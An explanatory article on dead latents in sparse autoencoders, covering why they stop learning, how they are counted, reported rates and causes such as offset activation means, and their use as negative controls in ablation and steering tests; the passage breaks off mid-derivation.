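# Dead latents in sparse autoencoders, and random or dead features as negative controls in causal tests

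## What a sparse autoencoder computes and why interventions on it need controls

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Its units, one per direction, are called latents (or features in many papers). Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks produce their outputs, use SAEs to look for latents they can name, such as one for French text or one for profanity. Some latents, called dead latents, never activate on any input.

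Dead latents are mostly a nuisance because they take up memory and computation and contribute nothing, but researchers also use them as controls. When a researcher switches on a latent and the model's output changes, the change is hard to interpret without comparing it to the effect of the same intervention with a direction that should not matter. That direction could be a dead latent, a random direction, or a live latent with an unrelated meaning.

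### From activations to latents

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words). At every layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector x. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, x has 768 entries.

A single entry, or neuron, can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Bricken and colleagues suspect the cause is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. If this is right, the units worth finding are directions in the space of activations, and there should be more of them than neurons, with only a few in use at any one token. Bricken and colleagues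 trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, and most of their close analysis concerns a run with 4,096 latents.

The computation has four steps. The notation follows *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026), with the matrices written out one latent at a time.

1. Subtract the bias. The SAE has a learned vector b, the same for every input, and starts from x − b.
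2. Encode. Latent i has an encoder weight vector wᵢ and a number cᵢ, which give its pre-activation: aᵢ = wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ.
3. Apply the sparsity rule σ, which sets most latents to zero: zᵢ = σ(aᵢ).
4. Decode. Latent i also has a decoder direction dᵢ, and the reconstruction is x̂ = b + Σ zᵢdᵢ.

Training adjusts all of these parameters to reduce the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². The encoder vector wᵢ determines when latent i fires, and the decoder direction dᵢ is the direction the latent adds to the reconstruction x̂ when it fires. These two vectors are separate parameters and can point in different directions. The full set of decoder directions is called the dictionary.

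### The sparsity rules

Three versions of step 3 are in common use.

The oldest of them is ReLU with an L1 penalty. ReLU keeps positive pre-activations and sets negative ones to zero, so zᵢ = max(0, aᵢ), and the training loss becomes ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣzᵢ. The added term penalizes having many latents on, but it also penalizes large activations, so it shrinks the values of the latents that should fire. Halving every zᵢ and doubling the length of every dᵢ also halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction. To prevent this, training has to hold the decoder directions at length one or weight the penalty by their length.

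TopK autoencoders replace the penalty with a fixed number of active latents, which avoids the shrinkage. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) keep the k largest pre-activations at each token, set the rest to zero, and train on the squared error alone. Several of their runs use k = 32. Every token gets exactly k latents, however simple or complicated it is, which Gao and colleagues think is probably not ideal.

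JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold θᵢ. The latent outputs its pre-activation aᵢ unchanged if aᵢ exceeds θᵢ, and zero otherwise. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) combines JumpReLU with a penalty on the number of active latents (L0) instead of their summed size. The loss on any given input does not change when θᵢ moves slightly, so ordinary gradient descent cannot learn the threshold. The paper instead uses an estimated gradient, which is nonzero only when a pre-activation is very close to the threshold.

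### Why a latent that never fires gets no training signal

A latent counts as dead if it has not fired on any input in a stated window of data, which Gao and colleagues set at 10 million tokens. Simon and colleagues point out that this can happen in two ways in a TopK SAE. The latent's pre-activation may be negative on every input, or it may sometimes be positive but never large enough to rank among the top k.

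Either way the latent is stuck, and a line of calculus shows why. Write r = x − x̂ for the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. The gradients of the squared error with respect to the latent's own weights are

∂L/∂dᵢ = −2 zᵢ r

∂L/∂wᵢ = −2 (dᵢ · r) σ′(aᵢ) (x − b)

where σ′(aᵢ) is 1 if the latent passed the sparsity rule and 0 if it did not. For a silent latent zᵢ = 0, so the decoder gradient vanishes. Its σ′(aᵢ) is 0 as well, and the encoder gradient vanishes with it. The gradient for cᵢ contains the same factor, as does anything an L1 penalty would contribute. Averaging over a batch does not help if the latent is silent on every input in it.

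The term dᵢ · r measures how well the latent's direction matches what the reconstruction is missing. It can be large even for a dead latent, but the loss still provides no gradient towards using that latent, because the term is multiplied by zero.

The argument covers only the latent's own weights under the ordinary reconstruction loss, and a dead latent can still recover in other ways. All the latents share the bias b, which keeps learning through the live ones and changes the pre-activations of the dead ones as it moves. In a TopK SAE, the pre-activations of competing latents may also shrink until a dead latent ranks among the top k. Simon and colleagues observed both kinds of recovery, though recovery through the bias can be very slow. In a JumpReLU SAE, the threshold θᵢ also receives a training signal when a latent's pre-activations fall just short of it, and the threshold falls if letting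 the latent fire would reduce the error by more than it would increase the penalty. This happens only within a narrow window, whose width Rajamanoharan and colleagues set to 0.001 on normalised activations, so a latent that stays well below its threshold gets no signal.

### Ablation and steering

An SAE by itself only describes activations. To find out whether a latent affects the model's behavior, researchers change the activation in one of two basic ways and run the rest of the model on the result.

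Ablation removes the latent's contribution: x′ = x − zᵢdᵢ.

Steering adds a multiple of its direction: x′ = x + αdᵢ.

If dᵢ has length one, α is the length of the push. Clamping a latent to a fixed value v is steering with α = v − zᵢ. Gao and colleagues ablated latents one at a time to see how many of the model's next-token scores each one changed. They also clamped a profanity latent in a GPT-2 SAE to negative values. The model then produced much less profanity, although it still produced some when copying from the prompt.

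When a latent is silent (zᵢ = 0), ablating it leaves x unchanged. Steering along dᵢ still changes x, because dᵢ is stored in the weights whether or not the latent has ever fired.

Ablation and steering also support different conclusions. Ablation tests whether a latent is necessary. If a researcher removes the "French" latent while a model is continuing a French text and the model still writes French, the latent was not necessary there, perhaps because other latents carry the same information. Steering tests whether the latent's direction is sufficient. If adding the direction while the model processes an English prompt makes it write French, the direction can produce French at that strength, but the model may not rely on it when writing French without steering.

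Ablating a latent and switching it on often give different results. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested 405 latents from SAEs on Pythia, a family of small open language models. It took each latent's supposed concept to be the next token on which the latent fired disproportionately often. An ablation counted as support if it damaged prediction of that token clearly more than prediction elsewhere. Ablation supported the supposed concept for 45% of the latents, and switching a latent on where it was normally inactive did so for 65%. A latent that fails one of these tests may well pass the other, so failing an ablation test is weak evidence that a latent is irrelevant.

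### Negative and positive controls

Suppose a researcher finds a latent that fires on French text and adds ten times its direction to the activations on a set of English prompts. The output changes, and sometimes it is in French. This result alone does not establish that the latent represents French.

But a push of length ten may move the activations well outside the range that the later layers received in training, and this could change the model's behavior in many ways, including making it switch to another language. To rule this out, the researcher needs a negative control, a comparison intervention that should not produce the effect if the claimed explanation is right. Here, the control is a push of the same length, at the same layer and on the same prompts, along a direction unrelated to French. If the control produces French just as often, the original result no longer supports the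 claim.

How useful a control is depends on what the researcher counts as the effect. If any change in the output counts, almost any large intervention will produce the effect, and the control will look much like the feature being tested. For a feature thought to make the model write in French, checking whether the output is in French is a far better measure, because it excludes garbled English.

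A positive control checks that the test can detect a real effect, using an intervention that researchers already have good reason to think produces one. The Pythia study built its positive controls from the direction that most directly raises the model's score for the concept's token. In the two set-ups on the 160-million-parameter model, the ablation test detected 90% of these controls. In the two on the 410-million-parameter model, ablating them often had the wrong relative effect, so they could not validate the test there. A latent that fails the test in the 410-million-parameter set-ups may have no specific role, or the test may have missed it.

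### Where the idea comes from

Controls of this kind are older than SAEs. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods that highlight the pixels supposedly responsible for an image classifier's decision. They replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top, and separately trained classifiers on shuffled labels. A map that stays the same after these changes cannot show what the network learned. Two popular methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, failed, while plain gradients and GradCAM passed. The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

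The results of these checks depend partly on the images used, so a control can have confounders of its own. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the checks on custom tasks, including images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and both plain and guided backpropagation passed.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) applied the idea to probes, small classifiers trained to read a property, such as part of speech, off a model's activations. A probe can score well because the activations encode the property, or because the probe is powerful enough to learn the task by itself. The paper's control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can succeed only by memorising the tags. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus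 its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control-task accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Multilayer (one hidden layer) | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes score about the same on the real task, but the control shows that the multilayer probe could have got most of its score by memorising words.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this interpretation. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but another of the paper's tests indicated the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the control task's assumption that the representation cannot help a probe predict random labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden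 States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a stricter control. It shuffles the real labels only among hidden states at the same position in a chain of reasoning, so a probe cannot beat the control by using position alone.

Probes show what a researcher can extract from a model's activations, but the model may not use that information. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore studied the effect of removing a property from BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They deleted the directions in BERT's activations from which linear classifiers could recover the property, then measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words.

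### Two rival explanations

Elazar and colleagues recognized that any modification of the activations might hurt performance, whatever information it removed, so they compared each targeted removal with the deletion of the same number of random directions. Removing fine-grained part-of-speech information deleted 585 directions and cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. Deleting 585 random directions cut it to 56.5%. Part of speech seems to matter, but random damage on the same scale would account for nearly half of the drop. For grammatical dependency labels, with the words masked, targeted and random removal both reduced accuracy to 4.67%. By the rule Elazar and colleagues had set, this is no evidence that BERT uses the labels.

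One explanation that a control must exclude is that any perturbation of that size would have the same effect. This can be a problem even with carefully chosen interventions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) re-examined the removal method used by Elazar and colleagues and found that random projections did more harm than targeted ones in two cases out of three. The problem disappeared with two more precise removal methods. A control also needs more than one random draw. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023), a model that kept as few as three random dimensions sometimes matched its original accuracy and sometimes fell far below it, so a single draw that happened to preserve accuracy could make an important direction look irrelevant.

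The other explanation is that any active latent would produce the same effect. Comparing against random directions does not rule this out. Training fits an SAE's live latents to activations the model actually produces, and later layers may respond to those directions differently than to an arbitrary vector. A "French" latent could then have a larger effect than every random direction without being any more specific to French than other live latents. Ablation has the same problem, since removing anything the model is using at a token can disturb its predictions there.

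To exclude it, the control has to be another live latent that resembles the tested one in everything except its supposed meaning. The Pythia study used up to three such controls for each latent, taken from the same model and layer, with similar firing rates and activation sizes but different top concepts. It scored these controls on the tested latent's concept. For the French example, one might steer with a German latent and a latent for legal English. If the German latent produces French about as often as the original does, the original probably has more to do with switching away from English than with French.

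## How latents are counted as dead, and how many are

No one can run an SAE on every possible input, so whether a latent counts as dead depends on the data used to check it, and researchers choose that data differently.

### Windows and corpora

Gao and colleagues took their window of 10 million tokens from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet model that first appeared in 2024. During training, they apply the window to the most recent tokens, so a latent stops counting as dead as soon as it fires. With their usual batches of 131,072 tokens, the window spans about 76 training steps.

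Simon and colleagues count a latent as dead during training if it hasn't fired for 256,000 examples, and at evaluation if it never fires on 100,000 held-out examples. They checked several kinds of model to justify the second number, and found that the dead rate levelled off at around 100,000 examples.

Tokens are not the only unit. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained SAEs on GraphCast, a DeepMind forecasting model that covers the globe with 40,962 nodes and computes an activation vector, or embedding, for each one. They call a latent dead if it has not ranked among the top k for the past 5 million node embeddings. That sounds like a lot, but it is only about 122 snapshots of the world's weather. The snapshots are six hours apart, so if they arrived in chronological order the window would cover about a month, and a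 latent for a winter pattern could be silent throughout a July window. Shuffling the snapshots would avoid this. (The same paper also uses "dead" features for a different problem, in which a few latents fire on every example and leave most of the dictionary unused.)

The number of latents counted as dead also depends on the corpus. Simon and colleagues took the activations for their vision SAEs from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. A latent that never fires on those photographs might still fire on a street map. Gao and colleagues cut their text into pieces of 64 tokens, so a latent that responds only to something deep into a long document would never fire.

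### How often a rare latent looks dead

Suppose a latent fires on a fraction p of tokens, and its firings are independent of each other. The chance that it stays silent for N tokens is

(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−pN)

If the latent fires once in 20 million tokens on average, then pN is 0.5 for a 10-million-token window, and the chance of silence is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. In a running count, this latent would be on the dead list about 61% of the time, even though nothing about it changes. The same formula gives the chance of looking dead for other rates and windows:

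| Average firing rate | 100,000 inputs | 1 million | 5 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 37% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 1 million | 90% | 37% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 1 in 20 million | 99.5% | 95% | 78% | 61% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

Real firings tend to cluster. A latent for a rare surname may fire several times in one article and then not again for a very long time. If the latent that averages one firing per 20 million tokens fires in bursts of five, it averages one burst per 100 million tokens, and the chance that a 10-million-token window contains no burst rises to about 90%.

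The formula also gives an approximate upper limit on the firing rate of a latent that stays silent throughout a sample, though it can't show that the rate is zero. A latent with a firing rate of 3/N has about a 5% chance, e^(−3), of staying silent for N independent inputs, so a latent that does stay silent probably has a lower rate than that. The limit is about 1 in 3.3 million for 10 million tokens and about 1 in 33,000 for 100,000 examples.

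Whether 1 in 33,000 is rare depends on the size of the SAE. In a TopK SAE with n latents, the average latent fires once every n/k tokens. With the default settings of Simon and colleagues (8,192 latents, k = 64), that is once every 128 tokens, so a latent that stays silent for 100,000 examples is far outside the normal range. One of the GPT-2 SAEs that Gao and colleagues trained has 2 million latents and k = 32, so its average latent fires about once every 63,000 tokens. A latent firing at that rate would have a 20% chance of staying silent for 100,000 examples and being counted as dead. Bigger SAEs therefore need longer windows.

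### Reported rates

| Source | Latents | Model | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | 34 million | Claude 3 Sonnet | about 65% |
| Gao and colleagues, no mitigation | 2 million | GPT-2 small | up to 90% |
| Gao and colleagues, with mitigation | 16 million | GPT-4 | 7% |
| Simon and colleagues | 8,192 | GPT-2 | near zero |
| Simon and colleagues | 8,192 | AlphaFold3 | 72% |

Gao and colleagues report that only 12 million of an SAE's 34 million latents were alive. At the time, this looked like a serious obstacle to building larger dictionaries, because the share of dead latents tended to grow with the size of the SAE.

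The drop from 90% to 7%, often presented as the main result, does not measure the effect of the mitigations alone, because the two figures come from different language models and dictionaries of different sizes. The 2-million-latent SAE on GPT-2 small provides better evidence. When Gao and colleagues trained it with an auxiliary loss for dead latents, matched starting directions for encoder and decoder, or both, the number of dead latents generally fell after an early spike.

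The number of dead latents changes during training, so the count also depends on when the researcher makes it. Gao and colleagues did not have the compute to train the 16-million-latent SAE to convergence. The 7% that were dead amount to more than a million latents, and longer training might have reduced that number further. MacMillan and Ouellette found that their sparser SAEs, which allow fewer active latents per node, took much longer to bring dead latents into use. Some of these SAEs still had dead latents after training on all 40 years of weather data.

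Simon and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on a middle layer of each of several models, using the same architecture, dictionary size, sparsity and auxiliary losses. For each model, they tried the same range of learning rates and kept the run with the lowest reconstruction error. Almost no latents died on GPT-2. On AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, 72% died, leaving about 2,300 of the 8,192 in use. Across all the models, the share of dead latents ranged from under 5% to over 95%. Even within one protein model, ESM3, more than 80% of latents were dead in early layers and fewer than 20% in later ones. Simon and colleagues attribute most of this variation to how far a layer's average activation is from zero.

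Two SAEs trained on GPT-2 small are near opposite ends of the table, one with up to 90% of its latents dead and the other with almost none. The SAE with more dead latents had about 250 times as many latents in total, half as many active per token, and no mitigation, and it read from layer 8 rather than layer 6. A low death rate in one SAE therefore does not guarantee a low rate in a much larger one on the same model.

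### Latents that fire, but hardly ever

A count of dead latents can also miss latents that are nearly as useless. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (February 2024), a set of informal research notes, Templeton, Batson and Henighan revisit a finding from *Towards Monosemanticity* that most latents in very wide SAEs fell into what they call an "ultralow density cluster". A latent's density is the fraction of tokens on which it fires, and these latents form a separate clump at the bottom of a histogram of densities. They fire very rarely and have no obvious meaning.

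In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, found the same cluster of low-density latents. His SAE had no dead latents by a strict definition, although the low-density ones were probably doing very little. Their encoder vectors all pointed in nearly the same direction, and this direction was the same when he trained again from a different random start. Their decoder directions looked random.

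Anthropic suggests that training never gave these latents a useful decoder direction. Whenever one fired, training pushed its activation down, which shrank its encoder weights on most of the model's neurons towards zero. The weights that survived were on a few neurons weakly active across the whole dataset. After the SAE subtracts its bias, those neurons contribute almost the same nonzero value at every token, so weights of the right sign on them act as an extra negative bias and keep the latent inactive. This would explain why the encoder vectors share a direction while the decoder directions look random. Anthropic blames the L1 penalty for suppressing latents before they become useful. It reports results on larger models that are consistent with parts of this account, but asks readers to treat the note like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

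An L1 penalty is not the only way to get near-dead latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, trained SAEs on artificial activations, which they made by adding together directions from a known list of 16,384 features. The SAEs had 4,096 latents each and trained on 200 million samples. The count of dead latents used a window of 1 million samples. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the average number of active latents per sample (L0) from 15 to 45 and found more dead latents at the lowest setting in two designs that have no L1 penalty:

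- BatchTopK SAEs, which apply the top-k rule to a whole batch at once, so that some inputs can have more active latents than others.
- Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the input by themselves. These had the larger increase.

Both designs already had an auxiliary loss to revive dead latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked more closely and found that the latents counted as dead still fired occasionally, but much too rarely to show up in the window.

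In a language model, a latent like this might represent a rare concept. That is unlikely for a latent that never fires in a million samples of the synthetic data, because even the rarest feature appears in about 1 in 2,000 samples, or roughly 500 times in total. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the SAEs had settled into poor local minima, meaning solutions that small changes to the weights do not improve. Standard L1 SAEs had no trouble with dead latents on the same benchmark, provided the penalty was increased gradually. Researchers working on a real model have no list of its true features, so they cannot easily tell a rare concept from a wasted latent by its firing rate.

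### Checking a latent on the test prompts

Suppose a researcher picks a latent as a dead control because it never fired on 10 million tokens of English web text. If the test prompts are Finnish chat transcripts, that is weak evidence that the latent won't fire on them. The researcher could no longer assume that ablating the latent does nothing if it fired on even one test token.

Rare firings can matter even when the prompts resemble the original corpus. A latent that stays silent for 10 million tokens could still have a firing rate of up to about 1 in 3.3 million. At that rate, it has a 0.3% chance of firing on 10,000 test tokens, so a researcher who uses 1,000 such latents as controls should expect about three of them to fire.

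Checking whether the control latents are dead in an experiment takes little compute. It requires running the encoder on every token, including any text the model generates, and recording each control latent's largest activation. In a steering experiment, the encoder has to read the model's activation before the steering vector is added, because adding αdᵢ changes latent i's own pre-activation by α(wᵢ · dᵢ), and a large α can make a dead latent fire.

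A latent can be silent on a small set of prompts without being dead. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) selected latents related to refusing harmful requests, then used 99 prompts to measure which latents tend to fire together. So many of the selected latents never fired on those prompts that Khan and colleagues warn against relying on summary statistics for this measure. Most of the silent latents are probably not dead, because they were selected by the difference between how often they fired on refusal-related prompts and on neutral text.

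A live latent can easily be silent on 99 prompts. One that fires on 1 prompt in 100 has a 37% chance of missing all 99. If each prompt has 50 tokens, the 99 prompts contain about 5,000 tokens, and a latent that fires once in 10,000 tokens has about a 61% chance of being silent on all of them. Over a 10-million-token window, the same latent would fire about 1,000 times, so training has had many opportunities to shape its decoder direction. A researcher who steers with it as a "dead" control may therefore be adding a meaningful feature to the model's activations.

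## Why latents die

Some latents are dead before training starts, and others stop firing during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists three causes: starting weights that place a latent where activations are rare, a sparsity penalty that is too strong early in training, and competition from latents that have already captured the common patterns. The best evidence concerns the SAE before training. Simon and colleagues found that in the worst-affected models most latents were dead before the first training step. They had expected unusual activations to corrupt the gradients and gradually break the encoder.

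### How a large mean silences latents

In these models, a few entries of the activation vector are large and almost constant across all tokens. For example, one entry might be about 1,000 on every input while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. Before training, the SAE's biases are zero, so latent i's pre-activation is wᵢ · x, where x is the activation vector and wᵢ is a random unit vector. If wᵢ has a weight of +0.01 on the large entry, that entry adds 10 to the pre-activation. The other entries together typically add or subtract about 1, so the latent fires on every input. With a weight of −0.01, the large entry subtracts 10 and the latent never fires. Whether a latent fires depends on the input only if its weight on the large entry is very close to zero.

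The same reasoning works for any set of activations. If μ is the average activation vector, the pre-activation splits into a constant part and a varying part:

aᵢ = wᵢ · μ + wᵢ · (x − μ)

Simon and colleagues call wᵢ · μ the shift, which is the same for every input, and wᵢ · (x − μ) the signal, which depends on the input. They measure how far the shifts outweigh the signals with a ratio called outlier severity:

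γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖

Here σ is the vector of standard deviations of the individual entries, not the sparsity rule, which is written with the same letter. The offset can be spread across several entries. One entry with a mean of 1,000 gives the same ‖μ‖ as ten entries with means of about 316, and so the same γ if the variation is the same.

A large mean can cause both kinds of death that occur in a TopK SAE, which Simon and colleagues call dead-by-ReLU and dead-by-TopK. If a latent's shift is strongly negative, no input lifts its pre-activation above zero, so it is dead-by-ReLU. A latent with a modest positive shift is dead-by-TopK because latents with larger shifts always outrank it. When γ is very high, roughly the same k latents are active on every input, so even the live latents carry little information about the content.

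### The share of latents that start out dead

Simon and colleagues derive formulas for both routes. They assume that the encoder vectors are random unit vectors, the biases are zero, each latent's signal is normally distributed across inputs, and the inputs are independent. The argument for dead-by-ReLU latents has four steps.

1. In d dimensions, the dot product of a random unit vector with a fixed vector μ is approximately normal, with mean zero and standard deviation ‖μ‖/√d. This is how much the shifts vary from latent to latent.
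2. By the same argument, a latent's signal has a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√d.
3. Over N inputs, the largest signal is about C standard deviations above zero, where C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For N = 100,000, C is 4.26. A latent whose shift is below −C‖σ‖/√d will probably never fire on any of the N inputs.
4. The share of latents with a shift that low is the probability that a normal variable with standard deviation ‖μ‖/√d falls below −C‖σ‖/√d.

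The √d cancels, which leaves

P(dead-by-ReLU) = Φ(−C/γ)

The same formula therefore applies to AlphaFold3, whose activation vectors have 384 entries, and to models with 4,096. The number of inputs has little effect. At γ = 5, checking 1 million inputs instead of 10,000 lowers the predicted share from 23% to 17%.

For the other route, the latent has to exceed the k-th largest pre-activation instead of zero. At high γ the shifts almost completely determine the ranking, so this bar is nearly the same on every input. It sits at the shift that only k of the n latents exceed, which is t_k standard deviations above the average shift, with t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n). Repeating steps 3 and 4 with the higher bar gives

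P(dead-by-TopK) ≈ Φ(t_k − C/γ)

With k = 64 and n = 8,192, t_k is 2.42. The formulas then give these rates:

| γ | Never above zero | Never in the top 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| Limit as γ grows | 50% | 99.2% |

The two columns overlap and should not be added together, because the TopK formula also counts latents that never rise above zero.

The limit for dead-by-ReLU is 50% because a random encoder vector is equally likely to point towards the mean or away from it. The limit for dead-by-TopK is 1 − k/n, where only the 64 latents most aligned with the mean survive. A larger share of latents die in wider dictionaries because t_k grows with n/k. At γ = 5, raising n to 65,536 with k still at 64 increases the predicted share from 94% to about 99%.

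### How well the formulas fit

Simon and colleagues first tested the formulas on artificial activations. Each sample had 50 entries and was the sum of five directions, drawn from a list of 100, plus a constant offset in one entry. Increasing the offset always increased the number of dead latents. Nothing else about the data changed, so an offset mean can cause death. The dead-by-ReLU rates closely followed the predicted curve. They then fixed the offset and changed the amount of variation around it. The death rates followed the same curves, so death depends on the ratio γ, not on the size of the mean alone.

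They then computed γ and the initial death rates for 454 layers from 19 models of language, images, proteins and DNA. Without fitting any parameters to the data, they found a Spearman correlation between the two of 0.82 for dead-by-ReLU and 0.89 for dead-by-TopK. This measure compares two rankings and equals 1 if they agree perfectly, so it only tests whether layers with higher γ have more dead latents, not whether the predicted percentages are right. Neighbouring layers of a model also tend to resemble each other, so the 454 layers provide far fewer than 454 independent tests, though the relationship also held within model families.

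The result depends on rescaling every token's activation to a common size before computing γ, as Simon and colleagues did. The rescaling is well justified, because multiplying a token's activation by a positive number doesn't change which latents rank in the top k, but large differences in size between tokens inflate ‖σ‖ and make γ look too small. In DINOv3-7B, a vision model, γ computed without rescaling had a correlation of −0.61 with the death rate, the opposite sign from the one expected.

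The formula predicts the percentage of dead latents more accurately for some models than for others. AlphaFold3 has a γ of about 15, for which the formula predicts 98%, and about 98% of its latents were dead at initialization. ESM3 has a γ of about 8 in the middle layer that Simon and colleagues used most. The formula predicts 97% for that γ, but they report only 83% dead.

Heavy tails probably explain much of that gap. If the signals were normally distributed, the largest of 100,000 should be about 4.3 standard deviations above zero. In layer 29 of ESM3, it was typically 8. A latent whose shift is six standard deviations below zero should be dead according to the formula, but a few extreme inputs in that layer make it fire. At γ between about 5 and 15, some layers of ESM3 and a related model had 5–15% fewer dead-by-ReLU latents than predicted. Simon and colleagues therefore treat the ReLU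 formula as an upper bound. Latents that fire only on extreme inputs are not necessarily useful, since they may fire so rarely that they are near-dead.

The TopK formula has a different weakness at low γ. It includes only the effect of shifts on the threshold for the top k, and Simon and colleagues find that it becomes accurate only above a γ of about 3. Below that, the signals also spread out the pre-activations, which raises the threshold, so more latents should die than the formula predicts. At γ = 1, with k = 64 and n = 8,192, the formula predicts that 3% of latents die. Replacing t_k with t_k√(1 + 1/γ²), which accounts for the extra spread under the same assumptions, gives about 20%.

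Both formulas describe the SAE before training. Many latents recover during training if the mean is not too large, so a layer's initial death rate can be much higher than its final one. Removing the mean cut the initial death rate on AlphaFold3 from 98% to under 5%, which is the strongest evidence from real models that the mean is responsible.

### Variance in too few directions

On Evo1, a model of DNA sequences, removing the mean helped much less. The share of dead latents at initialization fell from 96% to 73%, and about 58% were still dead after training. This seems to be because Evo1's activations vary almost entirely along a few directions. In a principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, 4 of the 4,096 directions (principal components) account for 99% of the variance.

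If component j has direction uⱼ and variance λⱼ, the variance of a latent's pre-activation is

Var(aᵢ) = Σⱼ λⱼ (wᵢ · uⱼ)²

Random encoder vectors all give about the same pre-activation variance when the λⱼ are similar. But if a few λⱼ are much larger than the rest, the latents that happen to align with those components have much more variable pre-activations and fill the top k on almost every input. On Evo1, live latents had a median variance 2.9 times that of dead ones.

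Variance only partly determines which latents die. A latent with moderate variance can die if it follows the same component as a stronger latent, because both peak on the same inputs and the stronger one always ranks higher. Low-variance latents can survive if they peak on inputs where the strong ones have low values. When Simon and colleagues gradually evened out the components' variances, the share of dead latents on Evo1 fell steadily from 73% to zero, which is good evidence that the uneven variance caused the deaths.

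Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, found a milder version of the problem in language models. A transformer layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. Both add their outputs to the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer. Wang and colleagues compared these activations by their effective rank, a measure of how many directions the data really use:

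effective rank = exp(−Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ)

where pⱼ is direction j's share of the total spread. If the data spread equally in all d directions, the effective rank is d. Attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of the maximum, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

These percentages are not comparable with those of Simon and colleagues, who use the same formula but calculate pⱼ from variances. Wang and colleagues use singular values, which are proportional to standard deviations. If data vary in two directions, one with ten times the standard deviation of the other, the effective rank is 1.36 using singular values and 1.06 using variances.

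In SAEs trained on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, the activations with a lower effective rank generally had more dead latents. These are the results of Wang and colleagues for SAEs with 16,384 latents and k = 32:

| Activations | Effective rank (of 4,096) | Dead |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 7 attention output | 2,351 | 85% |
| Layer 7 residual stream | 3,664 | 2% |
| Layer 15 attention output | 2,506 | 69% |
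| Layer 15 residual stream | 3,611 | 27% |
| Layer 23 attention output | 2,654 | 58% |
| Layer 23 residual stream | 3,634 | 0.1% |

Effective rank cannot be the whole explanation, because the residual streams at layers 15 and 23 have almost the same effective rank but very different death rates. Simon and colleagues' measure has similar exceptions. They suggest that many latents stay dead after the mean is removed when the effective rank is below about 2% of the number of entries. After mean removal, about 21% of latents were dead at initialization in the first layer of ESM3, where the effective rank is 1.44% of the number of entries, but only 2.3% were dead in the first layer of the vision model DINOv2-L, where it is 1.30%.

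Wang and colleagues call the causal mechanism unresolved and suggest it could involve the training process or competition between latents. They found that starting the latents inside the directions of highest variance prevented most of the deaths, while starting them inside a random subspace caused more. This supports the low-rank explanation but doesn't fully rule out an offset mean. Their SAEs started with biases of zero, so a large mean could also have killed latents. If the mean pointed along a direction with little variance, confining the latents to the high-variance directions would also have removed most of the mean's effect on them.

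### Sparsity pressure during training

Latents can also die in an SAE that starts with all of them alive. Gao and colleagues saw latents stop firing partway through training. An offset mean probably doesn't explain why 90% of the latents died in one of their GPT-2 SAEs, because Gao and colleagues centred the activations, as Simon and colleagues note.

In a ReLU SAE, the L1 penalty is an obvious suspect. For a latent that fires, with r = x − x̂ as before, the gradient of the loss with respect to its activation is

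∂L/∂zᵢ = −2 dᵢ · r + λ

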